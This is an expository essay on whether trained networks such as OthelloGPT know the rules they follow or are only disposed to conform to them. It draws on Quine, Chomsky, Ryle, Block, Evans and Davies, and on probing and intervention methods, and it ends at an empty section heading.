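# Whether learned models know the rules they follow or are only disposed to conform to them

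## Fitting a rule and knowing a rule

Implicit knowledge is knowledge that its possessor cannot put into words. Most adult speakers of English say "a big red ball" and balk at "a red big ball", yet few could state the word-order rule involved. Since the 1960s, philosophers and linguists have disagreed about what it means to say that such speakers know the rule. Some hold that the speakers have a standing tendency to speak as the rule requires, while others hold that something inside them corresponds to the rule and helps produce what they say. The disagreement now extends to neural networks, which are programs that acquire a skill from examples by gradually adjusting millions of internal numbers, without a programmer writing in the rules.

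### OthelloGPT

A board game is a convenient test case because nobody disputes its rules. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network called OthelloGPT on the game Othello. It is a small network similar to the language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, but trained on game moves instead of words.

In Othello, two players, Black and White, place discs on an eight-by-eight board that starts with four discs in the middle. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) sorts the conditions on a legal move into three: the square must be empty, the new disc must flank the opponent's discs, and it must be the mover's turn. A disc flanks when, in at least one direction, straight or diagonal, an unbroken line of the opponent's discs lies between it and another disc of the mover's colour. The trapped discs then flip to the mover's colour. Turns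 alternate, except that a player who can't flank any discs must pass.

*MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) defines a game as a starting board, a validation rule V that maps any board to its legal moves, and an update rule U that changes the board after a move. To find the legal moves at move 30 by following the rules, one must first apply U twenty-nine times. The game records that OthelloGPT trained on contain only the moves, without the boards or the rules. Each move is one of 60 symbols, one for every square outside the central four, so "A4" gives the square but not the colour of the disc or which discs flipped.

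Li and colleagues generated 20 million games of random legal moves to train the network, which has about 25 million adjustable numbers. At every point in every game, the network assigned a probability to each of the 60 squares, and the training procedure adjusted these numbers to raise the probability of the move that came next. Nobody gave the network the rules, or even the fact that C4 is next to B4. Because every legal move was equally likely, the best possible prediction, as *When Generative Models Act as Simulators* (2026) notes, is an even spread over the legal moves. Training therefore pushes the network towards the output of V and does not favour good moves.

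OthelloGPT's moves fit the rules of Othello very closely, but not perfectly. On games outside the training set, its top-ranked move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for the same network before training. A version trained on a much smaller set of human championship games did worse, at 5.17%. Cao and colleagues used a more demanding measure, the total probability that the network assigns to all illegal moves. That total stays low for most of the game but climbs to about 7% near the end.

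Li and colleagues tested whether the network had simply memorised the games. Othello has four possible opening moves, and they trained a fresh copy of the network on 20 million games that did not begin with C5, which excluded a quarter of all possible games. The error rate rose only to 0.02%. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) infers that the network "must have internalized some regularities in the game rules." It may have, but "internalized" could mean several things. The experiment rules out a store of whole game records, but the network could still be using a large number of small patterns that each work only on some boards. Li and colleagues themselves point out that different sequences of moves can lead to the same board.

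### Conformity and disposition

The error rates do establish conformity, meaning that the network's behaviour matches what the rules require, whatever produces it. This is a weak property, because the same behaviour can fit more than one rule. In *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, the philosopher Céline Budding (2025) illustrates this with a network that sorts pictures of cats from pictures of dogs. If all its answers are right, they fit the rule that pointy ears mean cat and floppy ears mean dog, but they may fit just as well the rule that slitted pupils mean cat and round pupils mean dog. Budding also describes a real vision model that labelled photographs of horses correctly because every horse picture in its data carried a watermark. The test pictures came from the same collection, so the test scores did not reveal this.

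A cyclist who rounds a corner conforms to a complicated set of equations. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* observes that she does not need to know them. Nobody supposes that the equations produce her behaviour. When a rule does produce behaviour rather than merely describe it, this can be called guidance. The philosopher W. V. Quine, who challenged the idea that unstated rules are at work in a speaker, used that word only for rules the agent can state.

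When people call a network a legal player, they usually mean not only that it made legal moves in the games someone tested, but also that it would do so in other games, including the vast majority that no one will ever play. That claim attributes a disposition to the network, a standing tendency to respond in certain ways in certain circumstances. The stock example is a fragile glass, which would shatter if something struck it and is fragile even if nothing ever does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) makes the general point that nothing about an object's actual behaviour ever seems to be necessary for it to have the dispositions it has.

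Under the simplest definition, an object is disposed to do M in circumstances C if and only if it would do M if C came about. Some cases don't fit this definition. A glass wrapped in packing material would survive a blow, but most people would still call it fragile. Or suppose a dead electrical wire is attached to a device that makes it live whenever a conductor is about to touch it. The wire would conduct if touched, so the definition counts it as disposed to conduct even while it is dead. The philosopher David Lewis dealt with the wire case by also requiring the object to have some intrinsic property that, if it lasted long enough, would join with C in causing M. His amendment is relevant to rules too, because it shows that an account in terms of dispositions need not ignore inner causes.

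### Knowledge that the knower can state, and knowledge that the knower cannot

Someone who has read the rule sheet knows the rules of Othello in a plainer sense, because they can state them when asked. *Knowledge, Implicit vs Explicit* describes such explicit knowledge as knowledge that can be "elicited from a subject by suitable inquiry or prompting".

An explicitly stored rule is written inside a system in a code that the system looks up. Budding's example is the expert system, an older kind of artificial intelligence that holds a database of statements. Asked for the capital of France, it finds the entry "Paris" and returns it. Budding calls this explicit knowledge, but storing a rule is different from being able to state it, and either can occur without the other. A chess program may consult a stored rule about castling at every move and have no means of reporting it. A person may recite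 a grammar rule from school and immediately break it. Budding holds that neural networks do not store rules as a database does, because the adjusted numbers determine how the network processes an input, and individual numbers do not generally match individual rules.

*Knowledge, Implicit vs Explicit* defines implicit knowledge as knowledge that questioning cannot draw out, that cannot become directly conscious and that the subject cannot articulate. This definition covers only what the knower cannot do, so it leaves open what the knower has.

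The modern argument over how to fill that gap began with the linguist Noam Chomsky's *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965). Chomsky defined a generative grammar as a system of rules that assigns a structure to sentences in an explicit and well-defined way, and he thought it obvious that every speaker of a language "has mastered and internalized" one. Speakers may be unaware of its rules, or even unable to become aware of them, and may describe their own knowledge incorrectly. Chomsky called this knowledge competence and distinguished it from performance, the actual use of language, which includes false starts and changes of plan in mid-sentence. He held that a speaker's dispositions to respond may be evidence of the mental reality beneath the behaviour, but cannot be the subject matter of a serious linguistics.

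He said less about how the internalised grammar operates. He insisted that a grammar is not a model of a speaker or a hearer, and that to say it generates a sentence is not to describe the steps by which anyone produces it. Philosophers still had to ask what "internalized" means and whether "knowledge" is the right word. The rules that linguists write down are abstract and technical, and they use concepts that most speakers do not have. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Stephen Stich observed in 1971 that a person who knows something will ordinarily assert it if asked, and can at least understand a statement of it. Speakers seldom meet either condition for the rules of their grammar. The encyclopedia concludes that those who credit speakers with such knowledge must argue for it, because otherwise it would be simpler to treat speakers like the cyclist, as people whom a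 theory correctly describes.

Two senses of "implicit knowledge" have come out of this. In the dispositional sense, knowing a rule implicitly is only being disposed to conform to a theory that someone else states. For example, a speaker knows a rule of grammar if she reliably speaks in accordance with the grammar a linguist has written. In the internal-state sense, the knower has an inner state that corresponds to the rule and helps cause all the performances the rule covers. The philosopher Martin Davies calls this "tacit knowledge", and Budding takes the term from him. It requires more than conformity, but the system doesn't have to store the rule in written form or be able to state it.

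### Two readers

Davies's 2015 encyclopedia article *Knowledge (Explicit, Implicit and Tacit)* has an example about reading aloud in which the two senses lead to different conclusions about people who behave alike. There are 125 strings of three letters, and 15 rules linking letters to sounds are enough to pronounce them all. These numbers fit a case where each of the three positions can hold any of five letters, which gives 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 strings and, with one rule for each letter in each position, 5 + 5 + 5 = 15 rules. If "b" can come first, the rule for an initial "b" applies to 5 × 5 = 25 strings, because any of five letters can follow it in the middle and any of five at the end. Each of the other rules also applies to 25 strings, and pronouncing any string takes three rules.

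Two readers, Syst and List, pronounce each of 125 strings in the same way. Syst applies the three rules, out of 15, that bear on the string. List has memorised 125 separate pronunciations, which makes it a look-up table, a system with a separate answer for each input and nothing shared between cases. Both conform to the 15 rules and are disposed to go on doing so, though neither has to be able to state any of them.

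If Syst loses the rule for an initial "b", Syst can no longer pronounce any of the 25 strings that begin with "b", a fifth of the total. If List loses one item, the other 124 are unaffected. List could end up with the same gap as Syst only by losing exactly those 25 items, which would be a remarkable coincidence. Similarly, if the initial "b" is given a new sound, Syst changes one rule and will pronounce all 25 strings the new way, including those no one has mentioned. List needs 25 separate corrections, and making one of them leaves the other 24 strings as they were.

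In the dispositional sense, then, both readers know the 15 rules implicitly, at least if the relevant dispositions are dispositions to pronounce strings. In the internal-state sense only Syst knows them, because only Syst has a single state that causes the right pronunciation in every case a rule covers (Davies calls this a causal common factor). Lewis's amendment does not separate the two readers, because List also has an intrinsic property that causes the right sound for each string. That property is the memorised item, which is different for each string. Forgetting and revising do eventually affect behaviour, and a defender of the dispositional sense may want to count them as further dispositions, but ordinary reading aloud would never reveal them.

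Syst and List are extremes. A reader in between could memorise the 25 possible opening pairs of letters and use five rules for the last letter. This reader would need 30 items and would also get all 125 strings right. Losing one opening pair would make the reader fail on five strings, and losing one final-letter rule would make the reader fail on 25. Such a reader has tacit knowledge of five of the rules but not of the other ten. OthelloGPT may well be a mixed case too. It cannot have a list of all possible games, because there are far too many, but many intermediate cases are possible between such a list and the three conditions on a legal move.

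### Looking inside a network

The story specifies what is in Syst's and List's heads. Researchers have to find this out for a network, but they have an advantage over people who study human readers because they can inspect every number inside the network.

Language models learn by predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word, or a square in OthelloGPT's case. Given the tokens so far, the network assigns a probability to each possible next token. It computes these probabilities through a stack of layers, each of which transforms the numbers it receives from the layer below and passes on the result. The numbers computed at each layer are called activations. They change with every input, whereas the weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed after training. OthelloGPT has eight layers. After each layer, it has 512 activations for every move in the record.

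A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some fact from a network's activations, for instance whether square E6 is empty, black or white. Li and colleagues found that probes could recover the board state from OthelloGPT's activations with few errors. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the network may not use it.

An intervention tests whether a network uses the information a probe detects in it. Researchers change the network's activations or weights and see how its output changes. Li and colleagues adjust the activations in the middle of a game until the probe classifies E6 as black instead of white, with every other square unchanged. They then check whether the network's predictions shift to the moves that would be legal on the altered board. This is the nearest equivalent to changing one thing inside Syst and checking which of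 the 125 strings come out differently.

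## The view that implicit knowledge is a disposition to fit the rules

Some philosophers hold that knowing a rule implicitly is just being disposed to conform to it. Others, including Quine, complain that nobody has explained what else it would require. If implicit knowledge is only this disposition, looking inside a network can't help to settle which rules it knows.

### Quine's two grammars

Quine (1970), in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, imagines two English grammar books, an old-fashioned one based heavily on Latin and a streamlined one by the linguist Otto Jespersen. He supposes that they are extensionally equivalent, meaning that both count exactly the same infinite set of sentences as correct. The boys at one Danish school learn English from the first book, the boys at another learn it from the second, and they all end up sounding alike. Both grammars fit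 the speech of all the boys, but each guides only the boys who learned it and can state its rules. Both also fit the speech of native speakers, but neither guides them, except for some rules they remember from school.

Quine agrees with Chomsky that speakers must have picked up some unconscious habit of building sentences out of parts, since English has infinitely many sentences and no one could have learned them one at a time. But he finds it obscure to say that there is a condition between fitting a rule and being guided by it, in which speakers heed a rule they cannot state. If there is such a condition, one of two extensionally equivalent grammars can be right about a native speaker and the other wrong. She would unconsciously prefer one set of rules to the other, even though both allow exactly the same sentences.

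It is hard to say what evidence could reveal this preference. The speaker's judgments about which sentences are correct cannot reveal it, because the grammars agree on all of them. Quine considers a sentence ABC which one grammar divides into AB and C, and the other into A and BC. For example, most grammars divide "fed the cat" into "fed" and "the cat", but a rival might divide it into "fed the" and "cat". Asking the speaker which division is the real one would not help, because the linguist wanted a test precisely because that question was unclear, and asking her does not make it clearer.

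One might reply that any rival grammar would be absurdly complicated. Quine answers that linguists could then keep choosing the simplest grammar that fits, and need not say anything about what speakers have in mind. The claim about speakers matters only if there are several manageable grammars, and Quine thinks there are, because mathematics has many equivalent axiom systems.

Quine allows that there could be an answer. If one grammar is at work in a speaker and its equivalent is not, he says, the difference must somehow connect with what she is disposed to do in observable circumstances. It might appear in which inferences she accepts, or in which ways of transforming one sentence into another. He complains that the people who claim one grammar is at work rather than the other have not said which dispositions would show this.

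### Chomsky's answer

Chomsky had already attacked the idea of a verbal disposition. He took a speaker's dispositions to be probabilities of saying various things in various circumstances, and he thought these probabilities useless. He said the chance that he would utter a given English sentence was indistinguishable from the chance that he would utter a given Japanese one. Quine replied that Chomsky had left out the circumstances. We don't measure a substance's solubility by how often it dissolves regardless of whether it is in water. Quine cared about a speaker's dispositions to assent, dissent, hesitate or find a sentence bizarre when someone offers it to her. Quine's argument is stronger, and language models illustrate his point well because the probabilities they compute are always relative to a given text.

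Chomsky had two better arguments. Someone who learns that whales are mammals will assent to a sentence she used to reject, yet her language has not changed, so a speaker's language can't simply be her dispositions to assent. He also pointed out that nobody observes a set of dispositions. Theorists postulate it from evidence, just as they postulate a grammar, so he saw no reason to be more suspicious of grammars.

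King (2019) reports in *Quine and Chomsky* that the general consensus is that Chomsky answered Quine adequately, but disagrees with it. Chomsky's second argument, at least, has a gap. It makes it legitimate to postulate a grammar, but it doesn't identify any observation that would favour one grammar over an equivalent one. King prefers the approach of the philosopher Michael Devitt, who separates the rules that describe the structure of sentences from the rules by which speakers process them. A linguist can then establish the structure rules and leave open whether anything in the speaker corresponds to them.

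### Ryle's regress

About twenty-five years before Quine's paper, the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued that rules often govern what people do without anyone consulting them. In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, Ryle (1946) attacks an opponent he calls the intellectualist, who thinks an action is intelligent only because the agent considers some rule or principle and then applies it.

Suppose, as the intellectualist does, that a chess move is intelligent only if the player first considers a suitable maxim. A player can do this badly, for example by thinking of the wrong maxim, so the considering must be intelligent too. It would then require the player to have first considered another maxim, about which maxims to consider. That step would require an earlier one, and so on, so no intelligent act could ever begin. Ryle compares this to a world where nobody has any money, so nobody could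 get a loan.

A second regress arises between considering a rule and acting on it. Ryle illustrates it with a case borrowed from Lewis Carroll. A pupil understands the premises and conclusion of an argument but doesn't see that the conclusion follows. His teacher gives him an extra premise, that if these premises are true, the conclusion is true. The pupil accepts it and still doesn't see that the conclusion follows. The teacher can go on adding premises forever, because the pupil lacks the ability to move from premises to conclusion, and accepting another truth doesn't supply it.

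Ryle concludes that "knowing a rule is knowing how", and that people show this knowledge by performing in ways that conform to the rule. Good chess players observe tactical principles without thinking of them, and people observe the rules of grammar in the same way. He rejects the suggestion that such people know the principles implicitly, calling it a "shuffle". A stupid player could memorise every maxim a clever player offered and still play stupidly, and Ryle thinks storing the maxims at some deeper level would not help.

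Ryle, however, requires more than conformity. Drill can get a circus seal to perform complicated tricks, but a recruit who learns to shoot also learns what mistakes are and how to correct them. Bäckström and Gustafsson, in *Skill, Drill, and Intelligent Performance*, take skill and habit to belong to different categories, and deny that Ryle was reducing skill to behaviour. By his standard, OthelloGPT's tiny error rate would not be enough to show that it has a skill.

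The regress argument works against the idea that every intelligent act begins with consulting a rule, but not against an inner state that produces the right behaviour without being consulted. Tacit knowledge requires only such a state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* also denies that the argument can be turned against inner states of grasping propositions, though it adds that opponents who assume such states beg the question against Ryle.

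### The queen that comes out early

One can check what is stored inside a computer program. The philosopher Daniel Dennett once heard the designer of a chess program say of a rival program, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because an opponent could usually count on chasing that queen around the board. But Dennett reports that nothing in the rival program meant anything like "I should get my queen out early".

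*Inexplicit Information* (Cummins, 1986) describes two ways this could happen. In the first, the program checks its pieces in order of value, lowest first, and turns to the queen only if no lesser piece has an acceptable move. This order seems to guard against bringing the queen out too soon, but the program's scoring of moves, designed mainly for the middle and end of the game, rewards aggression. Few opening moves are aggressive, so the lesser pieces' moves score badly and the program reaches the queen within the first few moves. In the second, the program uses a set of tactics for seizing the centre, and strong opponents exploit them to draw the queen out. Cummins remarks that early deployment is then really the opponent's goal.

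On a dispositional view, the designer's remark is true whichever of these mechanisms is responsible. Cummins disagrees, even for a program that contains the instruction "if it is early in the game then deploy the queen". In his view, the program executes that instruction but does not represent it. It can't use the instruction as a premise in reasoning or weigh it against evidence, as it might with its record of where the pieces stand. A rubber band executes the rule "if pulled, then stretch" in the same sense. Cummins therefore attributes a disposition to the program, not a belief. The distinction also shows how a machine escapes Ryle's regress, since it can run on instructions without having to consider them.

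The philosopher Jerry Fodor discussed the queen example in his book *Psychosemantics* (1987). Chandler explains in *On Being Inexplicit* (2000) that Fodor accepted that people ascribe beliefs where no inner state has the matching content. Fodor compared this with the word "water", which people once applied to all sorts of liquids. Chemists then identified H2O as the core case, the one that explains why water quenches thirst. For Fodor, the core case of a belief is an inner state that has content and helps to cause behaviour, and citing a belief explains what the system does only in core cases. Chandler reports that Fodor, like Cummins, treated the queen example as a matter of procedural knowledge, that is, of how the program runs.

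Fodor also pressed the example of the planets, which conform to Kepler's laws although nobody thinks the planets know those laws. A purely dispositional account has trouble excluding this case. Quine himself says that English speakers obey their grammar in the sense in which falling bodies obey the law of falling bodies, but he doesn't propose to call this knowledge. Chandler suggests repairing the account on Dennett's behalf by appealing to function. A pocket calculator has the function of giving answers that agree with arithmetic, whereas a planet's orbit has no function. The repair would suit trained networks. If training gives OthelloGPT the function of predicting legal moves, then its rare illegal moves are mistakes about Othello rather than perfect play of a slightly different game.

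Dennett (1988), in *Review of Fodor, Psychosemantics*, agrees with Fodor that talk of beliefs is indispensable for prediction, but finds no argument from this to Fodor's inner states. Dennett (1991), in *Granny's Campaign for Safe Science*, denies that there is any deeper fact for such states to settle. On this view, if every consideration of function favours crediting a frog with one belief, the frog cannot really believe something else. He accepts that function sometimes leaves the matter open. For example, a detector in a frog's eye may have the function of responding to flies or to small dark things, and evolutionary history does not settle which. Someone who uses function to say which rule a network knows should expect similar indeterminacy.

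### Summaries of what a speaker can do

A similar view to the dispositional one exists in the philosophy of language, where a theory of meaning for a language typically has axioms about words and theorems about sentences. For example, the axioms might be that "Fido" refers to Fido and that "barks" is true of whatever barks. Together they yield the theorem that "Fido barks" is true if and only if Fido barks. A speaker shows her understanding by what she does with sentences, so one might treat the axioms as a compact summary of what she can do, with nothing in her that corresponds to each one. On this view, two theories with different axioms and the same theorems would be equally true of her, like Quine's two grammars.

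The British philosopher Michael Dummett came close to this position in 1976. Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, quotes him as saying that if a Martian or a robot behaved in the ways essential to a speaker, we could attribute implicit knowledge of the correct theory of meaning to it "with as much right as to a human speaker", even if its internal mechanisms were entirely different.

Language models are something like Dummett's robot, and Millière and Buckner (2026) survey philosophers' positions on them in *The Philosophy of Language Models*. They say Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever (2025) hold a particularly strong version of the view that behaviour alone can justify ascribing mental states to a model. Cappelen and Dever argue that people reliably recognise when someone has answered a question, and should trust the same practice when a language model answers one. In their view, answering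 makes sense only against a background of beliefs and intentions, so anyone justified in saying that the model answered is also justified in ascribing beliefs and intentions to it, without first inspecting the network.

Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald (2024) reached a similar idea from a more sceptical starting point. They regard language models as cultural technologies whose words inherit their meaning from the human text the models learned from. But inheritance does not explain how models also seem to coin names for new things, such as the parts of a picture they have just drawn with typed characters. Lederman and Mahowald therefore propose that a model has the intentions needed for naming if the most tractable way to explain its behaviour is to ascribe attitudes to it. David Chalmers (2025) takes an intermediate position. He wants researchers to look inside models for "generalized propositional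 attitudes", states that resemble beliefs and desires but need not have all the features of human ones.

These proposals concern beliefs and intentions, but they could be extended to rules. We would then credit a model with a rule of grammar whenever doing so best explained what it writes. A model could fail this test. Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein argue that models' answers vary too much between prompts to indicate stable beliefs, and the same worry applies to dispositions. If a model changes its judgment of whether a sentence is grammatical when the question is reworded, it has no steady disposition to conform to the rule.

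### Block's machine

The best-known argument against the whole approach comes from Block, an American philosopher of mind. He argues against the idea that a system is intelligent if it can respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks. Such ideas had become popular through Alan Turing's test, in which a judge converses by teletype with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart.

Block considers every series of sentences that someone could type within an hour, an enormous but finite number. He imagines a large team of programmers recording all those that read as a conversation in which one party's contributions are sensible, perhaps by asking what his Aunt Bertha would say. A machine stores the list. When someone types a sentence A, the machine picks at random a recorded conversation that begins with A and types its second sentence, B. When the person replies with C, the machine finds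 a conversation that begins with A, B and C and types its fourth sentence. It continues this way for the full hour, whatever the person says.

The machine is designed to respond sensibly to anything, including remarks that nobody will ever make to it. Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because every clever thing it produces is something a programmer thought of earlier. He compares it to a man who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other.

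Block was writing about intelligence, but his example also applies to grammar. If the programmers write good English, the machine conforms to every rule of English for an hour and is disposed to do so in every conversation it could have. Yet it is a look-up table, like the reader List, but large enough to cover a whole language.

Block's example allows for intelligent minds unlike ours. He imagines Martians whose psychology differs from ours throughout, as if engineers had made a different choice at every point, and he calls them intelligent. He thinks there may be many ways to produce intelligent behaviour, but that searching a list of ready-made conversations is not one of them. To that extent he can agree with Dummett about the robot.

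One published reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, places the fault in the machine's linguistic behaviour, not in its processing. If that is right, a better description of the behaviour would exclude the machine without examining its processing. Block considers one such behavioural difference, which is that a machine whose conversations were recorded last year can't discuss this morning's news. But a castaway cut off from the world for twenty-five years couldn't either, and nobody would call him unintelligent for that.

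### Replies on behalf of dispositions

A more practical objection is that such a machine could never exist because there are too many possible conversations. Block calculates the number himself, starting from the psychologist George Miller's estimate that there are about 10^30 grammatical English sentences of twenty words. If 10^15 of them make sense and an hour's conversation uses a hundred, there are (10^15)^100, or 10^1500, possible conversations, which is more than the number of particles in the universe. Block answers that his argument only requires the machine to be logically possible, since his opponents were offering an account of what intelligence is.

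That answer works against a definition, but the arithmetic is still useful for understanding an actual network. A physical system with limited storage and very wide competence cannot be a pure table, so its dispositions are good evidence that it uses something shared between cases. Millière and Buckner make a similar point about language models, which memorise some passages word for word but have limited capacity to do so, and also produce text that appears nowhere in their training data. But this reasoning gives up the strict dispositional view, because it treats behaviour as evidence of what is inside the system. Block makes the same objection to opponents who add to their definition that the system must avoid an explosive search, since that is a condition on its internal processing.

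The arithmetic also leaves open the possibility of something between a table and a rule. Block suggests a hybrid that would do only as well as most people do in a long conversation. It would combine a fairly small store of conversations with tricks like those of Joseph Weizenbaum's early program, which imitated a psychiatrist by spotting keywords such as "father".

Defenders of dispositions can also argue that a speaker's competence seems to have no upper bound on the length of a sentence or conversation, while any lookup table is finite. Block points out that people stop too, because they tire, forget and die. Defenders can set those limits aside and say that a person would go on indefinitely if she had unlimited memory and stayed interested. But this separates her language ability from her memory and motivation, which is already a theory about inner mechanisms.

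Fodor's complaint that such ascriptions do not explain behaviour is harder to answer. If knowing a rule is just being disposed to conform to it, then a speaker who says "a big red ball" because she knows that size comes before colour says it because she is disposed to say such things. Block notes that Ryle accepted this consequence, holding that brittleness is merely the fact of breaking easily and not a cause of breaking. The usual defence is that the disposition also covers phrases she has never used, such as "a small green box", and so rules out that she got the order right by luck. This explains something, but the explanation is the same for a speaker and for Block's machine, which produce their phrases in very different ways.

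Dennett would say that ascribing knowledge to a system is justified when it helps us predict what the system does, and in practice it does help. Someone who knows only the rules of Othello can predict which moves OthelloGPT will treat as possible with far less work than calculating them from the numbers inside it. But this kind of success does not distinguish OthelloGPT from Block's machine, since a person chatting with that machine would also predict it best by treating it as a speaker of English. Telling them apart by what they do would require changing something in each, as with Syst and List, and seeing how much else changes. Quine left room for dispositions beyond verdicts on sentences, and the philosopher Gareth Evans later argued that we should look for them in patterns of learning and forgetting.

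## The view that implicit knowledge is an internal state that explains performance

Quine asked what could make one grammar right about a speaker and an equivalent grammar wrong. The philosopher Gareth Evans offered an answer in a 1981 paper on theories of meaning, and Martin Davies later developed it into an account of tacit knowledge. On their view, a speaker tacitly knows a rule if a single state inside her operates whenever she handles a case the rule covers.

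### A language of a hundred sentences

Evans imagined a tiny language with ten names (a, b, c, ...) and ten predicates (F, G, H, ...). Every sentence joins one predicate to one name, so there are 100 sentences. Sentences with "a" are about John, and sentences with "b" are about Harry. "F" means bald, and "G" means happy. So "Fa" means that John is bald, and "Gb" means that Harry is happy.

Wright (1986), in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?*, compares two theories of this language. The first, T1, is a list of 100 axioms, each giving the meaning of one sentence. The second, T2, has 21. Ten assign a person or thing to each name, ten give the condition for each predicate to be true of something, and the last is the rule that a sentence joining a name and a predicate is true if and only if the predicate is true of the thing named. Someone using T2 derives the meaning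 of "Fa" from three axioms, while someone using T1 looks it up in the list. The theories agree about all 100 sentences, so asking a speaker what the sentences mean will never show which theory, if either, she knows.

Evans proposed that tacit knowledge of such a theory is a set of dispositions, one for each name and predicate. A speaker tacitly knows that "a" refers to John if and only if she has the following disposition. When she hears "a" joined to any predicate, and she tacitly knows what it takes to satisfy that predicate, she will judge that the utterance is true if and only if John satisfies it. Evans defined tacit knowledge of a predicate in the same way, with the roles of names and predicates exchanged.

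Evans's account differs from the dispositional view because he used "disposition" in what he called a "full-blooded" sense, in which ascribing a disposition means ascribing an underlying state that causes the relevant behaviour. On this reading, T1 attributes 100 states to the speaker and T2, by Evans's count, attributes 20. Under T2, two states explain her reaction to any one sentence, and each state helps to explain her reactions to ten. Evans and Ryle could agree about how the speaker would respond to every sentence of the language, but for Evans there is a further fact about how many states cause those responses and which responses have a state in common.

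### Learning, losing and revising

Evans thought a good theory of the speaker's brain would settle which states she has. He suggested that, until there is such a theory, we look at how people learn and lose a language.

Suppose a learner has met only the nineteen sentences that contain "a" or "F", which together include every word of the language. If she goes on to understand the other 81 without help, she can't have learned the language one sentence at a time. Or suppose a speaker with a brain injury no longer understands "Fa". If people who lose "Fa" this way usually also lose the nine other sentences with "a", or the nine others with "F", that is evidence for T2, just as losing every string that begins with "b" would be evidence that a reader is like Syst and not like List.

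The evidence from learning is limited because speakers may not keep the knowledge they needed to learn a language. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, discussing a different argument, points out that such knowledge may be like training wheels, which a cyclist later takes off. A learner might work out the 81 sentences from their parts and then store each one whole. Patterns of loss are better evidence in this respect because they depend on the speaker's current state.

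But patterns of loss can mislead too. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020) describes a case that Davies invented in 1987. A speaker stores the meanings of the 100 sentences separately, in the cells of a ten-by-ten grid, and two types of nutrient keep the cells alive. When the supply fails along one row, she loses every sentence containing "a", exactly as if she had lost an axiom about "a", though she has no such axiom. Davies argues that the structure responsible for the pattern is not sensitive to the information in the cells, which means that the row would have failed whatever its cells stored.

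Davies therefore added a third kind of evidence, revision. Suppose a speaker is told that "Fa" now means that Peter is bald. If she has a single state for "a", she should begin to take "Ga" to mean that Peter is happy, though nobody has mentioned that sentence. The speaker with the grid will change only the cell for "Fa".

*Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* asks why a trick like the nutrients couldn't work for revision too. One could add a device to the grid that rewrites the rest of a row whenever one cell changes. But the device would have to work out from the new entry that "a" now stands for Peter, and then apply that to nine sentences that differ in every other way. While it did so, the system would contain a single state carrying the reference of "a", which the trick was supposed to avoid. Between revisions, though, the speaker would still understand each sentence from its own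 cell. Revision is therefore harder than loss to imitate without a shared state, but it doesn't prove that the shared state is used in ordinary understanding.

Revision also bears on a mismatch in Evans's paper. T2 has 21 axioms, but Evans attributed only 20 states to someone who knows it. Wright traces this to Evans's definitions. Anyone with the dispositions Evans defines for a name and a predicate is already disposed to combine the two correctly, so the axiom for combining them has no separate disposition to describe. But without that axiom, T2 cannot be used to derive the meaning of any sentence. Wright concludes that Evans had not given a satisfactory interpretation of T2.

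Evans's count fits a third theory, T3, better. T3 has no separate axiom for joining and instead builds the joining into the axiom for each predicate. Under its axiom for "F", combining "F" with any name makes a sentence that is true if and only if the thing named is bald. This leaves 20 axioms. Adding one more would be a 5% increase, which is presumably why Davies asked in the title of his 1987 paper whether a 5% difference can matter.

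He thought that it can, because T2 and T3 predict different patterns of revision. Suppose that joining a name to a predicate came to describe how things used to be, so that "Fa" meant that John used to be bald. A speaker with T2 could adjust by changing one state, which would change the meanings of all 100 sentences together. A speaker with T3 would need ten changes, one for each predicate. Patterns of loss are less helpful for telling the two apart, because a T2 speaker who lost her state for joining would understand no sentences, but neither would a T3 speaker who had forgotten every predicate.

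### Davies's mirror condition

Davies's account compares which axioms of a theory are used to derive which theorems (the logical structure) with which states of the speaker help cause which performances (the causal structure). She tacitly knows the theory if the causal structure mirrors the logical one. Wherever several derivations use the same axiom, the same state must help cause all the matching performances. For T2, one state must help cause her performances with the ten sentences containing "a", and another must help cause her performances with all 100 sentences, because every derivation uses the axiom for joining. Heal (1994), in *Simulation vs. Theory Theory*, calls this the best available account of tacit knowledge and takes the match between the two structures to be necessary and sufficient.

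In a 1990 formulation that Budding quotes, Davies considers input-output pairs that share a pattern, and asks whether the system has "a component mechanism or processor that operates as a causal common factor" in all of them. If it does, he calls the process causally systematic relative to that pattern. A system can therefore have tacit knowledge of one rule but not of another that covers many of the same cases. Budding describes a toy network that completes prompts about tourist attractions with "Paris" or "Berlin". Such a network might have one common factor for all prompts about the Eiffel Tower and another for all prompts about the Sacré Coeur, but none shared by both groups. It would then be systematic relative to the landmark but not relative to the city.

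Davies sets two other conditions. The inputs and outputs must register or represent something, which seems to exclude the planets, since their positions don't represent anything. The inputs that fall under a rule must also share some property that activates the common factor. Davies thought neural networks fail this last condition.

Conforming to a theory is neither sufficient nor necessary for tacit knowledge of it. The speaker with the grid gets all 100 sentences right but has no state for any word. Another speaker might have the right state for each of the ten names but have learned every predicate wrongly, taking "F" to mean happy and "G" to mean bald, for example. She misunderstands every sentence, but a single state leads her to take every sentence containing "a" to be about John. If someone corrects her about "F", she will at once understand ten sentences. By Evans's definition, she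 tacitly knows the ten axioms about names, even though she doesn't interpret any whole sentence as T2 requires.

The account also responds to Quine's complaint that nobody had identified the dispositions that would favour one equivalent grammar over another. Evans and Davies identify them as dispositions to learn, lose and revise in groups. Budding adds that an intervention can reveal the same structure directly. This reply works where the rival theories derive their theorems in different ways, but it doesn't obviously work where they have the same structure and differ in what their axioms are about.

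### A level between what a system computes and how

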